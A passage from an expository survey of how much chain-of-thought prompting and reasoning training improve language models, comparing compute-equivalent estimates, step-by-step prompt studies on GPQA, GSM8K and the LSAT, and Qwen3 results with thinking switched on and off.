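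For the remaining family, Anthropic's Claude, Ho and Berg assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. Anthropic calls Claude 3.7 an upgraded version of 3.5, which fits the assumption but doesn't establish it. The estimated gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. In one configuration, the gain on Mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond. The GPT models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, but the reverse was true for the Claude models.

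The Claude estimate has such a wide range that it hardly confirms the figure of 9. It is better evidence that the gain on these benchmarks was substantial than that it was close to any particular number.

### The baselines already wrote steps

GPT-4o was prompted to reason step by step in these tests, and a gain of 10 would mean something quite different if it had answered directly. Epoch AI reports using chain-of-thought prompting without examples on all three benchmarks, and testing only the chat or instruction-tuned version of each model. The programmer tadamcz's published code for the GPQA Diamond test, *Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)*, includes the sentence "Think step by step before answering" in its prompt.

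Ho and Berg therefore measured the gain from reasoning training on top of the gain from writing ordinary steps. The 2023 survey estimated how much more compute a model that answers directly would need to catch up, while Ho and Berg estimated this for a model that writes steps. Both figures are 9, but they come from different scaling curves, so multiplying them does not show that written reasoning is worth 81 times the compute.

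The gain from training a model to reason can be multiplied by the gain from writing out steps if both are measured on the same benchmark. Suppose a plain model that writes out steps would need nine times GPT-4o's training compute to match o1. The total gain over direct answering is then 9 multiplied by the written-reasoning gain of that larger model, which is how many times more compute a plain model would need to reach the same score without steps. A PaLM model's result on grade-school word problems can't be used as the second factor for GPQA Diamond.

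Differences in test settings add more uncertainty. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings, which developers often don't publish. The 10-point gap is large compared with the improvement from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, which was about 24 points in Epoch AI's data.

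### Better reasoning or just more of it

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, a long chain of thought before the visible answer. The weights are the same in both modes, so Ho and Berg could try to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. They compared Claude 3.5 with Claude 3.7, first in its ordinary mode and then with extended thinking. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, each would account for a factor of about 3.2 in a tenfold gain.

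The split between the effects of training and longer output is imprecise, because Claude 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even in its ordinary mode. Extended thinking then makes its output another 10 to 20 times longer. Ho and Berg's method attributes the effect of the first increase to training, which they list among their reasons for doubting the numbers.

Toby Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) reworked the same data to correct for this. Ord plotted Claude 3.7's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, which gave nearly a straight line. He used the line to read off the score Claude 3.7 would get if it wrote only as much as Claude 3.5. The difference between that score and Claude 3.5's is the improvement at equal length, and the rest of Claude 3.7's gain comes from writing more.

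| Benchmark | Improvement at equal length (points) | Further improvement from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92 |

The correction makes sense, and with it most of the gain comes from inference rather than training. The straight line probably exaggerates inference's share on Mock AIME, where Claude 3.5 scored close to zero and a real curve would flatten out. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and longer chains still contributed more than training.

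But the shares depend on which ingredient comes first. Ord trains the model and then lets it write more. OpenAI's voting results suggest that letting the untrained model write more first would achieve little, since 64 times the inference compute barely helped GPT-4o on AIME. Nearly all the credit would then go to the training that followed. The long chains account for most of the improvement, but Ord himself notes that reinforcement learning taught the model to use chains up to 30 times as long.

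Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* provides a check on the total. It cites two estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times more training compute. At that rate, 30 times more inference compute is worth about 10 times more training compute (30^(2/3) ≈ 10). This matches Ho and Berg's central estimate, but the exchange rate is so rough that the close agreement is partly luck.

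### The tasks that gained

Reasoning training raised scores on most of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg could check in Epoch AI's collection. They compared the average scores of reasoning models with those of their non-reasoning counterparts. Scores barely improved on about a tenth of the benchmarks and rose by more than five points on most of the others.

The exceptions include GeoBench, in which a model guesses where somebody took a photo, and a test of creative fiction. Ho and Berg suggest that reinforcement learning is harder for fiction than for mathematics because a program can mark a mathematics answer, while stories are hard to judge. They suggest that GeoBench may depend on how well a model handles images, which developers have probably put less effort into than mathematics. They aren't confident in either explanation, partly because reasoning models do better than plain models on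 VPCT, which also involves images. Reasoning models also do well on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creativity, where several outscored GPT-4.5, a larger plain model with a reputation for good writing.

Benchmarks also mostly contain questions with definite answers, so the share of real tasks that don't benefit is probably more than a tenth. In OpenAI's tests, people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks.

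By 2026, most leading models had an adjustable thinking budget, so researchers could measure the effect of each increase. *GIM* (2026) compares models' ability scores at neighbouring budgets. Going from a low to a medium budget added 0.37 on quantitative tasks and 0.31 on logical ones, but the largest increase, 0.42, was on spatial and intuitive tasks. Going from medium to high added 0.26 on logical tasks and 0.22 on quantitative ones, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 on world knowledge and on spatial and intuitive tasks. The first increase in thinking therefore helped quite broadly, but the gains from the second were more concentrated in logic and calculation, where chain-of-thought prompting had also helped most.

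### When reasoning training stops being cheap

The first reasoning models improved on their base models with very little extra training compute. Ord estimates that total training compute rose to about 1.01 times that of the base model, while each answer could take up to 30 times as much inference compute. He then asks how far developers could continue this way.

His main evidence is a pair of graphs in the o1 announcement that plot o1's accuracy on AIME against reinforcement learning compute and inference compute. Increasing inference compute about 100-fold raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A similar graph for o3, on another version of AIME, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88%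 over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

This was still worthwhile while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. Increasing it tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, raises total training compute by 9%. By July 2025, according to a chart from xAI, reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had used about as much compute as pre-training. From there, another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5. The extra compute also reduces the net benefit. If reinforcement learning doubles a model's training compute and produces a gain of 9, the net gain over spending that extra compute on pre-training is only 4.5.

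Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning improves models largely through longer outputs, but treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and there were few data points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one experiment at much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning method improved performance more than twice as fast with compute as an older one.

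The inference cost of reaching a given score has also fallen quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by only about three times in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost generally falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, but warns that small models trained on the output of larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in practice.

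### A longer answer or a larger model

Someone with a limited compute budget can instead use a larger model that writes less. In 2025, researchers tested this choice in a controlled experiment, which they have since revised. One teacher model answered each question twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. The researchers then trained small student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other and tested them on 18 benchmarks. Each student saw the same number of examples, so the only planned difference was whether they contained long reasoning.

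The plain answers included working as well as results. When the teacher was asked to find the limit of a mathematical expression, its plain answer simplified the expression step by step in about 1,400 characters. With reasoning on, it wrote about 11,200 characters and reached the same result. In mathematics, the experiment therefore also compares long reasoning with ordinary written steps.

Training on reasoning gave the smallest student a lower score on general multiple-choice questions than training on plain answers did, much as written steps had hurt small models in 2022. Reasoning helped far more in open-ended mathematics, where the model has to produce the answer itself. On those problems, the 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning beat the 14-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers. If the developer pre-trained both on the same amount of text, the compute-equivalent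 gain is at least 4.7, which is compatible with Ho and Berg's estimate.

The result reverses when the comparison includes the compute used to generate the extra text. Reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times as long as plain ones, and compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. If a plain answer from the 14-billion-parameter model uses 14 units of compute, a reasoning answer from the 3-billion-parameter model uses 15 to 60. Training the students on reasoning answers increases compute by the same ratio, because the examples are longer. At equal compute, plain models had the best or nearly the best accuracy in most comparisons.

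Reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, and only for models with at least 7 billion parameters. Smaller student models often failed, and their failed attempts tended to run long, so they used the most compute on the problems they got wrong. Cutting long attempts short reduced compute but also lowered accuracy.

Students trained first on plain answers and then on reasoning got most of the benefit when 25% to 50% of their examples contained reasoning. When the two kinds of examples were mixed together in the same proportions, the students improved in mathematics while still writing short answers. Like Ord's comparison at equal length, this suggests that some of the gain from reasoning training remains without the long chains. Above 50% reasoning, the students wrote long chains by default, which eliminated the saving from shorter answers.

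These student models learned by imitation, so the results may not apply to models trained by reinforcement learning. But imitation is the usual method at this size because it works better. DeepSeek reports an average score of 71.6 for a model trained on R1's output and 58.5 for one trained only by reinforcement learning.

### Two ways of counting the cost

Ho and Berg found that reasoning training was worth about ten times more compute, while the experiment with small models found that plain training was usually the better use of compute. Both can be right because they count different compute. Ho and Berg count the pre-training compute that a developer would otherwise need, but not the compute used to answer questions. The small-model experiment includes the compute used to train the students and to answer questions, but not the compute used to pre-train the students, since they started from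 existing models.

An invented example shows how the better choice can change. A developer wants to build either a 3-billion-parameter model that reasons in 5,000 tokens or a 14-billion-parameter model that answers equally well in 500. Pre-training takes 10 trillion tokens in either case. With six operations per parameter per token for training and two for inference, the costs are:

| Model | Pre-training (FLOP) | One answer (FLOP) |
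|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, long reasoning | 1.8 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10¹³ |
| 14 billion, short answer | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

The small model takes 6.6 × 10²³ fewer FLOP to pre-train but uses 1.6 × 10¹³ more for each answer, so it uses less compute overall until it has answered about 41 billion questions. Somebody who can download both models doesn't have to pre-train either one, so for them the larger model uses less compute from the first question.

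### What 2026 added

As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, has no newer compute-equivalent estimate for reasoning training. In February, Ho explained part of the difficulty in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Developers publish too little about the compute they use after pre-training, so existing estimates of progress in training methods don't fully capture this stage.

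The curve in Ho and Berg's method has also become harder to fit, because training compute no longer rises with each OpenAI release. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5, and attributed this to the company's focus on scaling up post-training.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) measures the effect over time instead. On three of its four capability measures, which mostly cover mathematics and programming, reasoning models started higher than non-reasoning models and then improved about two to three times as fast. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers changed several things at around the same time, including the amount of inference compute, so the faster trend can't be used to calculate the gain from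 reasoning training alone.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a chess study by Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. Because they controlled both pre-training and reinforcement learning, they could study how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between the two.

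With a small budget, nearly all of it should go to pre-training, since reinforcement learning achieves little with a weak model. As the budget grows, pre-training brings smaller improvements and the best share for reinforcement learning rises, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Within the range tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a fixed number of points, with larger gains for models trained on more games. So the value of reasoning training, like that of a chain-of-thought prompt, depends on the model's earlier training.

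Reinforcement learning mainly improved how often a single attempt succeeded. When larger models had 16 attempts and needed only one success, it added little, and more pre-training was often a better use of compute. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened good moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, but it also strengthened some wrong ones.

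Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model and mathematical text. They pre-trained versions of the model on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Versions with more pre-training improved faster during reinforcement learning and scored higher after the same amount of it.

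## 2025 to 2026: Asking a reasoning model to think step by step

Asking a chatbot to "think step by step" was still common in 2025. A reasoning model already writes a chain of thought before every answer, so the request may add nothing. Testing this requires measuring the prompting gain over the model's default behaviour.

### The Wharton study

In June 2025, a team based mainly at the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, tested eight models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked each question 25 times per condition. The conditions differed in what followed the question:

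- **Direct:** "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer."
- **Step by step:** "Think step by step."
- **Default:** nothing. The researchers also removed the line that fixed the format of the answer, so the model could reply as it liked.

They tried other wordings of the step-by-step request too, but these made a negligible difference.

Among the three reasoning models, average accuracy was 2.9 points higher with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct one for o3-mini, 3.1 points higher for o4-mini, and 3.3 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The step-by-step answers took about 10 to 20 seconds longer, an increase of 20% to 80%.

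The small differences are unsurprising, because a reasoning model told to answer directly still writes its hidden chain of thought and only omits the working from its visible reply. Neither prompt is the default, so these figures are only a rough guide to the gain from prompting. If the direct prompt makes the models think a little less than usual, the true gain is even smaller.

A gain of 3 points is worth little training compute. On the curve that put o1's reasoning training at about 9 times the compute, the gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 1.3. On Epoch AI's flatter trend across developers, the multiplier is about 1.8.

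The other five models were not reasoning models, and for them the direct prompt really did suppress the steps. These are the changes from the direct prompt to the step-by-step one, in points:

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions answered right all 25 times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | Significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
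| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.4 (not significant) | Significant fall |

The middle column gives the gains from written reasoning. The comparison with the default gave quite different results, because most of these models already wrote a short chain of thought before answering. According to the abstract of the full paper, *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), asking such models for steps "had little impact". So most of the 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash came from no longer forbidding steps, and a user who had never forbidden them would have gained little by asking for them. Meincke and colleagues therefore warn that asking for a direct answer can lower accuracy.

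### Higher average accuracy, lower consistency

Gemini 2.0 Flash got many more answers right on average (middle column of the table), but there were fewer questions that it always got right (last column).

Meincke and colleagues scored each model in four ways. Average accuracy is the share of all answers that were right. The other three count the questions on which at least 51%, at least 90% or all of the 25 answers were right. These measures can diverge. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions directly and always gives the same answers, which are right on 50 easy questions and wrong on 50 hard ones. When it writes steps, it is right 98% of the time on the easy questions and 30% of the time on the hard ones.

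| Measure | Direct answering (%) | With written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50 | 64 |
| Right at least 13 times out of 25 | 50 | 51 |
| Right at least 23 times out of 25 | 50 | 49 |
| Right all 25 times | 50 | 30 |

If the model has a 2% chance of making a mistake on each attempt at an easy question, it gets all 25 attempts right on only about 60% of those questions. The hard questions raise the average a lot, but their scores stay well below all of the thresholds.

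Something like this probably happened to Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose 17.2 points amount to 34 questions. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 26 fewer questions correctly with the step-by-step prompt at the strictest threshold and 14 fewer at the 90% threshold, while o4-mini answered 11 more at the 51% threshold. The average is the most relevant measure for somebody who asks once. A company that runs the same task thousands of times may care more about the strict thresholds, and the 51% threshold is the most relevant for anyone who takes a vote over several answers.

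Newer models still have a gap between accuracy and consistency, which averaged 10.3 points across models in *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking was right 80.3% of the time but had a consistency score of 74.0%.

### What one multiple-choice test can establish

GPQA Diamond covers only biology, physics and chemistry. Asking each question 25 times gives a precise measure of how a model does on those 198 questions, but doesn't make them more representative of other questions. If a model could answer 60% of a much larger pool, its score on a random 198 of them would typically be off by about 3.5 points, which is more than any of the reasoning models gained. (Comparing two prompts on the same questions reduces this problem.)

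The question format matters too, because a model can rule out options or guess on multiple-choice questions. Long reasoning helped the small student models of 2025 much more on open-ended problems than on multiple-choice ones, and the gain from prompting could also differ between the two formats.

### Models that write steps unasked

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting has shrunk mainly because models trained on worked solutions write out steps without being asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the remaining gain in three models from 2024: Mathstral, which the French company Mistral tuned for mathematics, and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. None of them is a reasoning model like o1.

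Each model solved the GSM8K test problems under several prompts. The simplest contained only the problem. Another started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step". In the others, solved examples came first, either from the GSM8K training set or from the model's own correct solutions to training problems. The researchers picked the examples at random and averaged over ten runs. These are the scores in percent:

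| Model | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Eight training-set examples | Eight of the model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral, 7 billion | 83.8 | 86.1 | 73.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 88.6 | 90.9 | 86.4 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.3 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 82.0 |

"Let's think step by step" added 2.3 points for Mathstral and Qwen, compared with the 30 points Kojima and colleagues measured for GPT-3 in 2022. Llama still gained 14 points, and one of its solutions suggests why. In the problem, 9 litres of a drink that is two-thirds water are mixed with 15 litres of another that is three-fifths water. Mathstral calculated the quantities step by step and got 15 litres of water. Llama began with the answer 16, reached 15 partway through its explanation, and then argued for 16 again. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to show the difference, and Llama often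 does better. But steps written after the answer didn't help in 2022 either, so a sentence that makes the model start with the steps can still be useful.

The effect of the training-set examples is harder to interpret. They lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 11 points, while examples using its own solutions did not lower it. Pushkin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which examples show the model how to reason but also distract it by making it adapt to somebody else's style and format. If the model no longer needs the guidance, the examples only distract it. Another possibility is that the human solutions are terse, and the model loses accuracy because it copies their brevity and reasons less. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

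The harm is also clear only for Mathstral. The paper's text gives Qwen's best score with training-set examples as 83.4%, but its results include 87.6% with four examples, one point below Qwen's score when given only the problem. Pushkin and colleagues predict that free-form answers will eventually beat "Let's think step by step" as well, but in their data adding that sentence still helped all three models.

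### Worked examples

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested worked examples on more models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using GSM8K and the 5,000-problem MATH test set. Every prompt already told the model to reason step by step, so the experiments measured what examples add to that instruction. For strong models such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions, the examples added nothing, however the researchers selected them. Solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 worked better as examples than ordinary ones, but they rarely beat the instruction alone.

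Worked examples still helped the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. This reverses the pattern of 2022, when examples helped only large models. Cheng and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned the reasoning patterns in training, while weaker ones still have to get them from the prompt.

To test whether strong models use the examples at all, researchers replaced half of the examples' tokens with "XXX". Accuracy mostly held up, especially in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the researchers concluded that the models largely ignore the examples' content. But in another of their results, adding examples changed which problems the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got wrong. It made 183 mistakes on GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight, but it missed only 91 of the same problems both times.

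Some of the apparent benefit of examples comes from scoring. Common evaluation programs take the last number in a response as the answer, and they misread many responses from models that have seen no example of the expected format. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected this, the advantage of examples disappeared. Pushkin and colleagues found an extreme case. After one example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the training set's format, and 86.9% when a second prompt asked the model to state the final answer from the same solution. With sixteen examples, the first method gave 81.1%, so someone who used only that method would have concluded that examples taught the model to reason.

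In programming, examples can still help by specifying what a function should do. Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, had six models write 195 Python functions, three times each. Two examples of a function's inputs and outputs raised the average number that Mistral Large got right from 79 to 89. This gain isn't evidence that the model needed help with reasoning, because the descriptions alone may have left the task unclear.

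The step-by-step instruction did little for most of these models. GPT-4o averaged 83 correct functions without it and 81 with it. The older GPT-3.5 also did very slightly worse with it, so the results for this instruction don't support Rudyk and colleagues' view, based on their GPT results, that prompting techniques lose value with each generation. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 68 functions to 74. The newer Mistral Large lost about three, but it has 123 billion parameters, so size may explain the difference just as well as age.

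### Prompt wording and temperature in reasoning models

Two studies from 2026 tested prompts only on reasoning models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the American law-school admission test. The first prompt contained only the question. In the second, Ku told the model to act as an expert instructor, identify the premises and conclusion, and then eliminate each wrong answer with reasons. In the third, Ku asked for only the letter of the answer.

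No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the three. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%. Scores that high leave almost no room for improvement, but two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored only about 57% and 63%, and elaborate instructions didn't significantly help them either. Their scores varied too much to rule out an effect of two points. Voting over five answers, once the most effective addition to a chain-of-thought prompt, raised the scores of the six stronger models by less than two points, because they tended to give the same wrong answer each time.

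The other study varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable one. Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, gave xAI's Grok-4.1 39 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with or without the instruction "Solve this step by step." With the model's reasoning mode on, it solved this many:

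| Temperature | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 21 | −2 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 20 | −3 |
| 1 | 20 | 23 | +3 |

Salah and Muneer conclude that users should choose the prompt and temperature together, and leave out the instruction at moderate temperatures. Their data are too thin to support this advice, because they ran each problem only once per setting and a difference of three problems could easily be chance. The combined results from all four temperatures are better evidence, and they suggest that the instruction made no difference. Grok succeeded on 87 of 156 attempts without it and 85 with it.

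They also report that the benefit of the reasoning mode grows with temperature, from 6 to 14 times as many correct answers as without reasoning. The ratio rose because correct answers without reasoning fell from 7 to 3, while those with reasoning barely changed, from 42 of 78 to 43.

### From "the prompt adds nothing" to "chain of thought adds nothing"

It is tempting to conclude from all this that chain of thought no longer matters. The inference fails because the prompting gain is a difference between two other gains:

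prompting gain = (prompted score − direct score) − (default score − direct score)

If a model writes steps by default, instructing it to do so adds little, however much the steps themselves help. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 23.1% in Kurtulush's test of direct answering. Pushkin and colleagues measured 88.6% by default and 90.9% with the instruction. The gain over direct answering was therefore 65.5 points without the instruction and 67.8 with it, so the instruction itself added 2.3 points. The two tests weren't identical, but their scores with written steps differ by only 0.2 points.

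The reasoning models show the same pattern when researchers turn off the hidden chain of thought instead of changing the prompt. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the table compares Ku's expert prompt with the plain question. All differences are in points.

| Model and test | Effect of the prompt | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7 billion, GSM8K | +2.3 | +68 |
| Grok-4.1, olympiad problems | −1.3 | +48 |
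| GPT-5, law-school test | −0.2 | +3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4, law-school test | +0.1 | +2.5 |

The effects on the law-school test look small only because the scores are so high. GPT-5 made about 12 mistakes with thinking mode on and 47 with it off.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the step-by-step instruction on a model released that year, so how much it helps these models is unknown, although there is little reason to expect a large gain. Researchers have tested the effect of switching on the models' reasoning. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), which asks models to classify astronomical observations, extended thinking raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 from 48.9% to 60.6%.

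In reasoning models, the thinking budget has largely replaced the step-by-step prompt. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tests both on predicting how well research ideas will do. GPT-5 became more accurate with each increase in its budget, though by less each time, and Qwen3 gained about 5 points from its thinking mode. A step-by-step instruction lowered Llama 3.1's score from 30.0% to 27.4%, but on a second set of ideas, reasoning raised its score from 12.8% to 36.3%. Reasoning can therefore help or hurt a model that wasn't trained for it, depending on the test.

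## 2026: What models can do when no written reasoning is allowed

A step-by-step prompt adds almost nothing to a model that reasons by default, so researchers have to remove the reasoning to measure how much it helps. The easy way is to switch off the model's thinking mode, which many models since 2025 allow. In a stricter test, the model must answer immediately, without first writing any text that could hold an intermediate result. The two methods give very different results because a model with thinking switched off usually still writes some steps.

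### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

Alibaba published scores for all eight sizes of Qwen3 with thinking switched on and off. Each model uses the same weights in both modes. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the company first trained its largest models to reason at length, then trained them further on a mixture of examples with and without long reasoning. To switch thinking off, the user's software puts an empty thinking section in front of the reply, and the model then writes its visible answer directly.

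The table shows percent accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, and on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions. It leaves out a 30-billion-parameter model that fits the same pattern.

| Parameters | AIME, off | AIME, on | Difference | MMLU-Redux, off | MMLU-Redux, on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.6 | 15.1 | +12.5 | 44.6 | 55.6 | +11.0 |
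| 1.7 billion | 9.8 | 36.8 | +27.0 | 64.4 | 73.9 | +9.5 |
| 4 billion | 19.1 | 65.6 | +46.5 | 77.3 | 83.7 | +6.4 |
| 8 billion | 20.9 | 67.3 | +46.4 | 79.5 | 87.5 | +8.0 |
| 14 billion | 23.3 | 70.4 | +47.1 | 82.0 | 88.6 | +6.6 |
| 32 billion | 20.2 | 72.9 | +52.7 | 85.7 | 90.9 | +5.2 |
| 235 billion | 24.7 | 81.5 | +56.8 | 89.2 | 92.7 | +3.5 |

In competition mathematics, the difference grows with model size, with most of the growth occurring by 4 billion parameters. With thinking off, the largest model scored only 5.6 points more than the 4-billion-parameter model, which is fewer than two problems. On the exam questions, the difference shrinks as models get larger, except for a rise at 8 billion parameters.

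Some of that shrinkage is a ceiling effect. The largest model already scored 89.2% with thinking off, so it couldn't have gained the 11 points that the smallest one gained. But thinking removed only 20% of the smallest model's errors, compared with 39% of the 8-billion-parameter model's and 32% of the largest model's. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the gain from thinking falls from 22.4 points to 6.8, but every model from 4 billion parameters up scored about 97% or 98% with thinking on.

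GPQA Diamond is more informative because no Qwen3 model scored above 71.1% on it, so even the best had plenty of room to improve. Thinking added 5.0 points in the smallest model and 22.7 in the 8-billion-parameter model, but only 13.8 in the 32-billion model and 8.2 in the largest. The 22.7-point gain is partly due to one odd score, since the 8-billion model did worse than the 4-billion one with thinking off. The drop from 13.8 to 8.2 doesn't depend on that score, and it is the best sign in the Qwen3 data that a larger model needs long reasoning less on some questions.

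All the Qwen3 models trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, so their scores give a rough compute-equivalent gain. On AIME, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with thinking on beat the 32-billion model with thinking off, so the gain is above 18. On MMLU-Redux, interpolating between neighbouring sizes gives a gain of about 1.9 for the 1.7-billion model and about 5 for the 4-billion model. The compute-equivalent gain can therefore rise with model size while the gain in points falls, as in the earlier example with two S-shaped curves.

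However, these ratios make the small models look better than they should. Alibaba trained the models with up to 14 billion parameters on the outputs of its larger models, and the ratios leave out the compute used to train those larger models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, training on these outputs took about a tenth of the GPU hours that reinforcement learning did.

### What the model still writes with thinking off

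Qwen3 models still write out reasoning when thinking is turned off. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured the length of Qwen3's answers to 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters wrote about 2,500 to 3,000 tokens per problem with thinking off, and 16,000 to 18,000 with it on. The Qwen3 table therefore compares long chains of thought with shorter ones, and it understates the full gain from written reasoning wherever the shorter ones help.

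On easy word problems, most of the gain from written reasoning may already come from a few short steps. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scores 88.1% on GSM8K with thinking off, in answers of about 250 tokens, and turning thinking on adds only 5.6 points. An older Qwen model eight times that size scored 39.9% when Kurtulush cut its answers off at 32 tokens.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) compared the two modes in 25 pairs and found that, beyond Qwen3 too, answers with thinking off often contain narration of the process, self-correction or repeated bits of reasoning. The amount of reasoning with thinking on also varies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used the lightest thinking setting of each of five model families, and the average number of reasoning tokens per call still differed by two orders of magnitude. A comparison between developers may therefore reflect their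 settings more than their models.

### Teacher exams and other tasks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, gave models 10,012 questions from teacher exams in the United States, China and India. The table gives the average scores of four Qwen3.5 models, in percent. The last column shows the share of the gap to a perfect score that thinking closed.

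| Parameters | Off | On | Difference | Share of missing points recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 76.3 | 83.9 | +7.6 | 32 |
| 9 billion | 79.8 | 87.1 | +7.3 | 36 |
| 35 billion | 84.8 | 90.8 | +6.0 | 39 |
| 397 billion | 90.4 | 94.1 | +3.7 | 39 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the gain from thinking halves in points but rises slightly as a share of the points each model missed without thinking. As with MMLU-Redux, larger models would seem to benefit less from reasoning if the gain were measured only in points.

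Li and colleagues also compared the two modes question by question for one model and sorted the results into 20 groups. Thinking raised the score in 18 of them. The largest gain they mention is 26.1 points, on the American mathematics questions, where the model wrote about 3,800 extra characters per question. The score fell by 2.1 points on the Chinese questions about general principles of teaching, despite about 4,500 extra characters, and by 1.7 points in the Chinese structured interview, despite about 5,200.

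The paper attributes these figures to Qwen3.6-35B, but its main results give that model 85.2% with thinking and 85.1% without, which is hard to reconcile with gains in 18 of 20 groups. The figures would fit Qwen3.5-35B better. The interview result is also weak because two language models, one of them the largest Qwen3.5, graded the answers, so the 1.7-point drop could come from the graders' preferences. The general finding doesn't depend on this comparison, though. Across the Qwen3.5 sizes, thinking changed the score on teaching principles by at most 1.3 points in either direction.

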